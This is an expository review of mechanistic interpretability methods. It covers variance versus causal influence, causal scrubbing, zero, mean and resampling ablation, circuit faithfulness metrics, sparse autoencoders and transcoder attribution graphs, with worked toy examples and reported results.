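Measuring a score precisely does not help if the swaps were chosen arbitrarily. Asiaee cut one layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 neurons to 256, keeping those whose activations varied most, and compared the smaller network with the original under matching swaps. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

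## How much neuron-level variation a feature accounts for

Asiaee shrank the digit-recognition layer by keeping the neurons whose activations varied most. This makes sense only if those neurons are also the ones that affect the output, and often they aren't. A feature may account for most of the variation in a layer's activations but almost none of what affects the output, or the reverse.

### Two measures and how they come apart

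Let h be a layer's activation vector on a randomly chosen input, f the value of a feature and y the network's output. The share of the activity that the feature captures is

R² = 1 − E‖h − E[h|f]‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Here E is an average over inputs, E[h|f] is the average activation vector among inputs with the same value of f, and ‖·‖² is squared length. The fraction is the share of the total spread that remains once we know f. R² is 1 if f determines every activation and 0 if knowing f doesn't improve our guess of the activations.

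The share of the output's variance that is left once f is fixed is

E[Var(y|f)] / Var(y)

This is 0 if f settles the output, and 1 if the output varies as much as before.

Suppose a layer has two independent neurons, with variances of 100 and 1, and the output is simply the activation of neuron 2. A feature equal to neuron 1 explains about 99% of the layer's variance (R² = 100/101) but none of the output's variance. A feature equal to neuron 2 explains only about 1% of the layer's variance but all of the output's variance.

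The gap also appears in the thirteen-neuron network for hierarchical equality. These are the figures for its first hidden layer when all 16 inputs are equally likely:

| Feature | Share of activity captured | Share of output variance left |
|---|---|---|
| B1 alone | 17% | 100% |
| B1 and B2 | 33% | 0% |
| G1 to G4 | 100% | 0% |

B1 and B2 determine the answer but account for only a third of the variation in activity. The other two thirds reflects which object in a mismatched pair was the 1, which doesn't affect the later layers. A low R² therefore doesn't count against an algorithm, since a good abstraction leaves out whatever the network doesn't use.

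The output measure can miss a variable that affects the answer only in combination with others, as the row for B1 alone shows. Swapping B1 changes the correct answer in half of all swaps, but knowing B1 alone does not reduce uncertainty about the answer, because the answer depends on whether B1 and B2 agree. It is therefore safer to apply the measure to a complete set of variables.

### Variance and influence in trained networks

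Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features and give each through a separate output. In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and learned to output the value of one input and whether the sum of four others was odd. It did both perfectly on new examples. The two features had equal roles in the output, but the easy one, the value of the single input, accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Plotted along the two directions of greatest variance, the layer's activations formed two clusters that matched the easy feature and showed hardly any trace of the hard one.

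In a further test, pushing the activations along each feature's direction flipped the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other, except when the pushes were extremely large. The hard feature needed smaller pushes. Keeping only the high-variance directions would have discarded half of what the network does.

How much variance a feature accounts for depends partly on how the network was trained. The gap between easy and hard features narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, and features that appeared in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than equally hard ones that appeared in 50%. This bias is not simple to correct, because its direction can change with the architecture. In one experiment with images, colour dominated in plain convolutional networks, while shape dominated in networks with skip connections.

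*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a larger gap in a large language model. Researchers at Anthropic looked for the directions that make the model more likely to produce a given word, either now or later in the text. They estimated one direction per word by averaging the effects of small changes in activations over 1,000 prompts. They then split the vector for a concept into a sum of a few of these directions and a remainder. They report that the sum, with 16 directions, typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance of the concept vectors. Swapping this part for the matching part of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5%.

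The test favours the smaller part because the researchers selected its directions for their influence on words and then used words as the outcome measure. With these directions suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, so the rest of its activity also has a function. The share of the variance that is relevant depends on which output we measure.

However, some variance may be nearly irrelevant. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which the highest-variance direction at one location had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token, although a sparse autoencoder used 593 features to represent it.

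Variance is a better guide when researchers follow it through the layers. At the output, h and y are the same, so R² equals 1 minus the share of output variance left. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) divides each layer's variance among a list of concepts and reports how much none of them explains. The paper tests this on skin-cancer classifiers, with an artificial microscope lens added to some of the images. The lens accounted for some variance in the early layers of every classifier compared, because it was in the image. That variance faded before the output in a classifier trained without the lens, but persisted to the output in one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images.

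A linear probe was less reliable than the new method. As the researchers made the lens more strongly correlated with melanoma in the test images, the probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the lens in the classifier that had never trained on it. The new method attributed less than 1%. Its figures still depend on a convention, because it credits variance shared by two concepts to the stronger one, which may not be the one the network uses.

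### Grouping states that have the same effect

Correlation also distorts the output measure. If the two neurons in the first example were linearly related with a correlation of 0.9, a feature equal to neuron 1 would leave only 19% of the output's variance unexplained, even though changing neuron 1 would still have no effect on the output. To rule out such cases, we have to compare interventions.

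The rule by which Chalupka and colleagues group detailed states does this. In symbols, for two states h₁ and h₂:

h₁ ~ h₂ if and only if P(y | set h to h₁) = P(y | set h to h₂) for every y

They group effects in a similar way, putting two outcomes in the same class if every intervention makes them equally likely. The resulting division of states, called the fundamental causal partition, is the coarsest one that keeps all the information about what interventions do. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, each class contains all the states with the same activation of neuron 2, so neuron 1's activation doesn't affect which class a state is in.

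Applying the definition to part of a layer takes more care. For G1 and G2 in the thirteen-neuron network, we have to compare the effects of settings separately for each state of the second pair of objects. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) always have the same effect and (0, 0) has the opposite one, so the definition puts the first two in one class and (0, 0) in another, as we want. If we instead let the second pair vary at random, each of these settings would give the answer "same" half of the time, and the definition would merge them all.

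An exact partition is also too strict for most trained networks. Nearly any change in a language model's activations shifts its output probabilities a little, so almost every activation vector would have its own class. Chalupka and colleagues' algorithm merges groups with similar effects, and interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the final answer. Both approaches allow coarse descriptions, but they require researchers to decide which differences matter.

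Interventions are also expensive in most sciences. Chalupka and colleagues prove that passive observation can reduce the number needed. If we group states by the outcomes that usually accompany them, each group will, except in special cases, lie entirely within one causal class, so one experiment per group is enough to determine its class. Researchers who study neural networks need this shortcut less, since they can run as many interventions as their computers allow.

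### Too coarse and too fine

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give numbers for the cholesterol example, in which a class mixes states with different effects. In their made-up population, total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of LDL and HDL is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if that one is LDL and 0.1 if it is HDL. They call an instruction to set total cholesterol to medium ambiguous, because it doesn't specify the levels of LDL and HDL.

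Observation doesn't help, because with the frequencies Spirtes and Scheines assume, about 61% of people who happen to have a medium level would have heart disease, which matches the result of neither intervention. A randomised trial would also produce a single number, but one that would depend on the drug or diet used, and nothing in the trial would show this. Spirtes and Scheines think it more honest to report the whole range of possible effects, or to answer "can't tell".

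In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Setting total cholesterol to medium now has a determinate effect on heart disease, even though it doesn't specify the levels of LDL and HDL. Its effect on another disease, which depends only on HDL, is still indeterminate. So a grouping can be safe for predicting one effect but not another. Similarly, merging two activation states may be harmless for predicting one of a model's answers but cause errors in predicting another.

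In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo asks for causes that are proportional to their effects, meaning that they are enough for the effect and contain nothing it doesn't require. His example is a pigeon that pecks at anything red and pecks at a scarlet target. "It pecked because the target was scarlet" is too specific, and "because the target was coloured" is too broad, since the pigeon ignores green.

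Some philosophers object that a cause can be too specific and still be a cause. Elliott Sober and Lawrence Shapiro consider a rule that gives Y = 6 both when X = 3 and when X = 22. It seems wrong to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6 merely because X = 22 would also have caused it. James Woodward agrees in *Proportionality* (2021), and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. The claim about scarlet is true but omits the other reds, whereas the claim that any colour would have the same effect is false. This view seems right for neural networks too. An account of every neuron is true, but it leaves readers to work out which differences don't matter.

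*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* defines a proportional cause as the coarsest variable whose values all have determinate effects, which covers both the cholesterol and pigeon examples. The paper also argues for preferring such a cause because the statement about red and non-red entails the corresponding statements about particular shades, but not the other way round.

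This answers a puzzle from the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall about why we should prefer a variable with the values "red" and "non-red" to one with only the values "scarlet" and "cyan", which predicts pecking perfectly for the targets it covers. According to the paper, the scarlet and cyan variable is finer and covers fewer cases. This matters for interchange interventions because an experiment that used only scarlet and cyan targets could not show whether the bird responds to scarlet or to red.

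Franklin-Hall also imagines that the pigeon pecks when someone tickles it. "Red or tickled" is then coarser than "red" and equally determinate. According to the paper, it is the more proportional cause if tickling is among the possibilities under study. The best grouping thus depends on which interventions we consider.

### Descriptions of single neurons

A common way to describe a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and say what they have in common. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from those inputs. They took the image classifier ResNet-50, set one neuron at a time to zero (strictly, one channel, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places), and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. Averaged over all neurons, the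 results were:

| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Two well-known methods of the time relied on the top 15 and the top 100 images. An image in the top 100 had nearly eight times the effect of an average one, but 100 images are too few to account for much of the total. The effect was more concentrated in the last group of layers, where the top 10% of images accounted for 39% of it. These totals add up the sizes of all changes in loss, helpful or harmful, so they include many tiny changes that never altered an answer.

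A neuron's lower activations can also represent a different concept from its highest ones. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts its activation on any image. They score the description by how well its predictions correlate with the real activations, and by replacing the real activations with the predicted ones and measuring the effect on the network's output. On the replacement test, their descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier ones.

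Later work has extended the criticism. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that checking a description against the top inputs measures only recall. For example, "animal" would pass for a neuron that responds only to dogs, because every top image would show an animal. The paper instead checks descriptions using correlation across all inputs. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) links each concept to a range of a neuron's activations and removes only that range, aiming to disrupt one concept while leaving others intact.

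A description that predicts every activation of a neuron may still not explain what the neuron does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends describing both what activates a component and what happens afterwards. It also warns that the inputs that most strongly activate a direction often suggest a plausible meaning even when the direction is arbitrary. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares two ways of ranking neurons inside a language model's attention heads. One measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the category of the input, and the other measures how much the right answer's probability falls when the neuron is weakened or switched off. The rankings can differ for the same reason that neuron 1 could dominate a layer's activity without affecting the layer's output.

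### Six levels of claim

Because "the network has this feature" can mean so many things, Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. **Representation.** Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them.
2. **Accessibility.** A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, recovers the feature to a stated accuracy.
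3. **Identification.** A method recovers the feature's own direction from samples of activations, apart from its sign, its scale and its place in the list.
4. **Functional substitution.** The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the original activations.
5. **Causal deployment.** Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that the explanation names.
6. **Mechanistic faithfulness.** The explanation correctly predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to fit it, both inside the network and in its output.

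The accuracy in level 2 measures how well the activations predict the feature, whereas the R² at the start of this section measures how well the feature predicts the activations. In the layer with variances of 100 and 1, for example, a decoder recovers neuron 2 perfectly, although neuron 2 accounts for only 1% of the variance.

The share of a feature's variance that can be recovered also depends on the kind of decoder. Suppose one neuron stores the difference f₁ − f₂ between two features, each of which is independently present in 5% of inputs. A decoder that reads positive values as f₁ and negative values as f₂ errs only when both are present, and it recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers only 50%, no matter how rare the features are. A poor score for a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing from the representation.

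A claim at one level doesn't necessarily imply the claims at the levels below it. Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature passed a causal test but accounted for little variance, and a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour without working the way the model does. Level 4 concerns what the features leave out, which researchers can test by replacing it with values from other inputs.

A successful interchange intervention is evidence for level 5. When DAS has learned the directions, its score on the training swaps can't support level 6, because it was fitted to those swaps. Wu and colleagues' test of Alpaca on a new price range comes closer to supporting level 6, because it checked whether the alignment predicted the effects of swaps on prompts not used to train it.

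## Testing whether the variation left out matters

In the thirteen-neuron network, B1 and B2 account for only a third of the variation in the first hidden layer. If the later layers use nothing else, we should be able to randomise the other two thirds without changing any answer. Causal scrubbing generalises this test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), and Barez and colleagues still list it with interchange interventions as one of the two popular causal checks. An interchange intervention tests a predicted change in the output, while causal scrubbing copies in activations that should mean the same thing and checks that performance is preserved.

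### The procedure

The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. Two inputs are equivalent at a variable if they give it the same value. The test then runs as follows:

1. Draw a random reference input and start from the network's output.
2. For each part that feeds the output and appears in the explanation, draw a random input equivalent to the reference at that variable. The activation will come from this new input.
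3. For the parts that feed the output but do not appear in the explanation, draw any input at random and copy their activations from it.
4. Work backwards. To compute an activation chosen in step 2, treat its input as the new reference and repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds that activation, until the recursion reaches the network's inputs.
5. Compute the output from this mixture and score it against the correct answer for the original reference.
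6. Average the loss over many references.

The result is usually a percentage:

recovered loss = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the original network, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the loss unchanged, and 0% means that scrubbing raised it to L_random.

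### Scrubbing the thirteen-neuron network

Take (1, 0, 0, 0) as the reference, for which the right answer is "different". Suppose G1 and G2 record only whether the first pair matches, and G3 and G4 do the same for the second. We can then take G1 and G2 from any input whose first pair is mismatched, such as (0, 1, 1, 0), and G3 and G4 from any input whose second pair matches, such as (0, 0, 1, 1). The first hidden layer changes from 1, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 0, 0, but the output is still 0.01. No permitted draw changes the output for any reference.

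Now suppose G1 and G2 record only the first object. The replacement may come from any input that starts with 1, including (1, 1, 0, 0), which sets both neurons to 0 and changes the answer to "same". We can't predict from the first object whether the pair matches, so resampling flips the output half the time.

The table gives results for several explanations of G1 and G2, with the rest of the network running on the reference. The loss is the share of wrong answers, so L_model is 0 and L_random is 50%.

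| What matters in G1 and G2 | Wrong answers | Recovered loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the pair matches | 0% | 100% |
| The first object | 50% | 0% |
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| G1's activation, but not G2's | 31% | 37.5% |
| Both objects, in order | 0% | 100% |

The last row shows a weakness of the score. An explanation that treats more information as important allows fewer replacements, and one that treats everything as important allows none and always scores 100%. The recovered loss is therefore informative only alongside a judgement of how much information the explanation treats as important.

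The result of scrubbing also depends on the dataset. If the second object were always 0, "the first object is 1" and "the pair is mismatched" would be true of the same inputs, so resampling could not distinguish the two explanations. Because the procedure requires equal values, it can't swap activations between inputs if a continuous quantity, such as length, is similar but not equal.

### Results on two small language models

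Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In their account, three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two test whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, while the third tests whether the nesting depth ever goes below zero. The recovered loss was 88% when they added a detailed account of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they added one for the third head instead, and 72% when they added both. With both, a single run could combine activations from as many as 51 inputs.

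The researchers also tested induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting B after "A B … A". The textbook account of these heads recovered only 35% of the loss. The score rose to 86% when the researchers revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to let information flow through some extra routes. Some of that gain probably came from scrubbing less, since the extra routes are left unscrubbed, but the low initial score is evidence against the textbook account.

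In comments on the post a few months later, Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, said he was unsure what such percentages mean. An explanation could score 72% because it gets only minor details wrong or because it misses something essential. He later called the metric the most reasonable one available, but doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size. He preferred to judge work on model internals by whether it helps with some practical task. One commenter replied that results were better for toy networks that do modular arithmetic, where the published explanations did well under scrubbing.

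### Where the tests disagree

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation. Suppose the explanation is that G1 and G2 together store a copy of the whole input, G3 and G4 store another, and the network computes its answer from the first copy alone. This is false, because G1 and G2 receive nothing from the second pair of inputs. But under this explanation, only an input identical to the reference is equivalent to it, so scrubbing replaces every activation with itself and the recovered loss is 100%.

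An interchange intervention reveals the error. If we copy G1 and G2 from a source, the proposed algorithm gives the source's answer, because its first copy now holds the source input. The network instead compares the source's first pair with the base's second pair. Its output agrees with the algorithm's only when the second pairs of the base and source both have matching items or both don't, which happens half the time. The IIA is therefore 50%, no better than a useless swap.

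Interchange interventions can also accept an explanation that causal scrubbing rejects. One example is an algorithm that stores only B1 and compares the second pair at its final step, which leaves G3 and G4 out of the explanation. Interchange interventions on B1 succeed every time because G3 and G4 keep the values they compute from the base input. Causal scrubbing treats neurons missing from the explanation as irrelevant and resamples them, which makes half of the answers wrong. The explanation would pass only if the researcher redrew the network's graph so that the final step included G3 and G4.

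A third test, for locally consistent abstractions, checks one step at a time. We take activations from an ordinary run, translate them into the algorithm's variables with an explicit map, and apply the algorithm's next rule. The result should equal what we get by running the network's next step and then translating. The story about copies of the input fails this test, since no map could recover four objects from G1 and G2.

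Checking each local step on ordinary runs is more lenient about duplicated parts than interchange interventions or scrubbing. Suppose two copies of the thirteen-neuron network run side by side, a final neuron averages their outputs, and an explanation mentions only one copy. The copies always agree on ordinary runs, so every local step passes. The explanation scores only 75% under interchange interventions, because the untouched copy can keep the average above zero when the answer should become "same", and scrubbing recovers only 50% of the loss. Whether the explanation should fail depends on whether we want to know how the network reaches its answers on ordinary inputs or everything that would affect those answers under intervention.

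The local test is stricter about steps that have no effect on the output. If a network's last layer always output "same" regardless of its input, causal scrubbing would accept any account of the hidden layers. Interchange interventions would too, if the algorithm also always output "same". The local test would still reject an account whose intermediate rules were wrong.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

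Ablation means replacing an activation in order to remove its contribution. Resampling is one way to do it, and researchers also often set activations to zero or to their average over a dataset. The choice can decide the result, as we can see by ablating G1 and G2:

| Replacement for G1 and G2 | Correct on all 16 inputs | Correct when the first pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| Zero: (0, 0) | 50% | 100% |
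| Mean: (0.25, 0.25) | 50% | 0% |
| Resampling from all inputs | 50% | 50% |

This network happens to encode a matching pair as zero, so the neurons look irrelevant on the eight inputs in the last column. No input produces the mean, and the later layers process it as a mismatch.

Zero ablation makes sense if zero is a neutral value, or if we want to know whether the network can work without a component. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the dataset and removes what varies, which assumes the network handles an average activation sensibly. Resampling keeps each activation realistic and breaks only its connection to the current input. Redwood Research prefer it because the claim being tested is usually that a component carries no relevant information, not that deleting it would do no harm. But resampled activations can still form unrealistic combinations. In the earlier test that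 kept G1 but resampled G2, both neurons were positive in one run out of 16, which never happens naturally.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) defend mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. At OpenAI, they trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero and searched them for the circuits behind simple tasks. They concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, but argue that unrealistic activations should hurt performance much more often than help it. As a further check, they removed the circuits themselves, and performance collapsed.

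They also describe a case in which swapping activations between paired prompts misses part of a circuit. The model had to tell whether a variable in a program held a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so swaps between them never changed the name and couldn't reveal the components that copied it. Mean ablation could reveal them because its averages came from the whole training distribution. This is a fair objection to using a narrow set of source inputs, but resampling from the whole training distribution would also avoid the problem.

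### How circuit scores depend on the ablation

To score a circuit, researchers usually keep it intact and ablate everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a formula much like the one for recovered loss:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is average performance on the task, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated.

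Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that such scores can be unstable. They re-examined a well-known GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers, who used mean ablation on whole components at particular tokens, had reported that the circuit preserved 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Ablating the connections between components instead pushed the median well above 100%, while ablating at every token lowered the scores. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero. Even with the method fixed, scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, so the average could look good even if the circuit failed on many prompts.

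A tiny transformer compiled from a known program illustrates part of the problem. At each position in a text, it computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information unchanged, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes it and makes the connection look essential. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this model because they used resampling while the reference circuit was based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, so a circuit can be optimal only for a set of prompts combined with a particular ablation.

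More recent work asks whether the scores at least rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made many circuits of equal size by exchanging components in published ones. They then counted how often the faithfulness score preferred whichever of two circuits did worse on new prompts. On the name task, a circuit did well if it gave the same answers as the full model, and on the year task if it gave a year later than the starting one:

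| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Choosing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |

With zero ablation on the year task, the wrongly preferred circuits gave a valid year about 26 percentage points less often than their rivals. The comparison favours resampling, since Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure performance on the new prompts. But reversals occurred even when both measurements used resampling, and the reversal rate was 13 to 24% among circuits from four automatic search methods. Restoring some of the model's original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected reversals, which suggests that changes to the model outside a circuit cause many of the errors.

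Some conclusions depend less on the choice of ablation method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran their experiments on five models and six tasks with both zero and mean ablation. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of whole components and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of neurons. The choice may have mattered less because they ablated only the circuit, which disturbs far less of the network than ablating everything outside it. Their main finding, that removing the component-level circuit for one task hurts other tasks about as much, also held under both methods.

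The number of components ablated sometimes matters more than the replacement value. Language models contain backup heads, which contribute little until other heads fail. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ranking heads by ablating them one at a time identified these backups with a score of 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement value; chance is 0.5. A ranking that took account of other ablated heads scored 0.94 to 0.97 across the four replacement values tested.

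A stricter approach is to search for the ablation that does the most damage. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary refine an explanation in whatever way most affected the scrubbed performance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a related test while training its explanations, which divide a model's weights into components. The output must stay close to the original when supposedly unimportant components are removed wholly or partly, both in random combinations and in combinations an optimiser chooses to maximise the error. Removing all of them at once is a much weaker test, because their effects might cancel out.

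## Explanations built from learned feature dictionaries

Every test described so far starts from a proposed explanation. That works for hierarchical equality or addition, where we can guess the algorithm, but we have no such guess for most of what a language model does. Researchers therefore also learn a long list of features, called a dictionary, from a network's activations without labels. They then look for the features that affect a behaviour, and only afterwards try to work out what those features mean.

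### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a list of feature values, and a decoder, which uses those values to rebuild x:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + … + b

Each feature i has a vector w_i for reading its value and a direction v_i, of length 1, for writing it back. The offsets c_i and b are constants. Training adjusts all of these to reduce a loss, averaged over activations from a large amount of ordinary text:

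loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises feature values above zero, so that only a few features are active on any one input. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that each feature uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, and that all offsets are zero. The dot products of the activation vector (2, 0) with these directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, and the decoder reconstructs the vector exactly as 2 × A = (2, 0).

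If A and B are both present with value 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43). This is half of the original vector, and the other half is the SAE's error.

The penalty itself introduces error, because it makes training favour values that are slightly too small. With λ = 0.1, rebuilding (2, 0) with a value of 2 for A gives a loss of 0.2, but a value of 1.95 gives 0.1975.

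### From a dictionary to a causal explanation

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the network uses the features. To test this, researchers put the dictionary back into the network. Every activation vector is the sum of its reconstruction and an error term ε:

x = x̂ + ε

If researchers drop the reconstruction error ε and pass only the reconstruction x̂ to the later layers, they can measure how much of the network's behaviour the dictionary preserves. If they keep ε, the network behaves exactly as before, and they can change one feature's value and measure the effect.

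Keeping the error can hide part of that effect. In the example with A and B both present, removing B but keeping the error gives 0.5 × A + ε = (0.75, 0.43). This equals A + 0.5 × B, so half of B remains in the error term.

Dictionary features also differ from perpendicular directions in that setting one can change the others. If we run the encoder on (0.75, 0.43), its reading for A rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although we changed only B.

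A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features per layer, too many to test one at a time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore estimated the effects from gradients:

estimated effect = (change in output per unit of the feature) × (change in the feature)

If a small increase in a feature raises the output by three times as much, and a swap would lower the feature from 0.5 to 0, the estimated effect on the output is −1.5. Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for every feature at once. The estimates were poor in the earliest layers, so a slower version was used that averages the gradient over ten points between the old and new values. The same approach estimates the effect of one feature on another.

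### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues applied the method to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". They trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, and treated each error term as a node in the circuit.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The comparison favours the dictionaries, because a single error node can contain everything the SAE missed at that location. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads from and adds to) severely disrupted the model, even though the errors made up only 1 to 15% of the activations'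 variance.

The circuit interpreted in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect the end of the relative clause, where the model needs that information again, and a third group promotes the matching verb form. This is a plausible account of part of the mechanism, but it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

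An explanation this incomplete can still be useful. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. Shi and colleagues report that the circuit contained 67 features, and a person who read their descriptions judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy from 24% to 76% on the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handled worst, while removing 55 random features changed nothing. Retraining the classifier's last step then raised that accuracy to 89%, close to the 92% of a classifier trained on balanced data. I find this the most persuasive result for dictionaries, because the person did not need examples that separated gender from profession.

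### Transcoders and replacement models

An SAE describes the activations at one location but not how the network computes them. Much of the computation happens in the MLPs, the blocks of neurons inside each layer. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features, so these features can replace the neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

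ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a_1 + W_2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here a_k lists the feature values at layer k, and W_k→ℓ holds the directions that those features write at layer ℓ. As with an SAE, training minimizes the squared error plus a sparsity penalty. Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders produces a replacement model. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Barez and colleagues still gave a figure of about 50% in late 2026.

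Agreement depends heavily on the prompts and on how much of the model researchers replace. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts written for its own tasks. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier performed almost normally when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but not when they replaced every layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator and found that pictures kept their composition and style but lost fine detail.

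### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more constrained version called a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and the scaling factors at their values from the original run. They also add an error term at every layer and token to correct the transcoder's mistakes. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, even if the dictionary is useless.

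This setup simplifies the input to each feature to a sum of contributions. Feature s contributes its value times a fixed weight to feature t, so a feature with value 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. In an attribution graph, arrows represent these contributions, running from the words of the prompt through the active features to the output. Error nodes have only outgoing arrows because nothing in the graph explains them.

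Two scores measure how much the error nodes matter. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or words and not from errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through any error node. For the 18-layer model, the results were:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement score | Average path length |
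|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |

Shi and colleagues suggest that shorter paths explain much of the gain in the replacement score, because they pass through fewer error nodes. A rough calculation supports this. If each step along a path keeps the fraction given by the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60, close to the measured scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores for cross-layer transcoders on the smaller models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement.

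Shorter paths are easier to read but can misrepresent the model. When the 18-layer model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them all into features at layer 1. The separate transcoders suggest that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in later layers of the original model. If they do, the merged graph omits that interaction.

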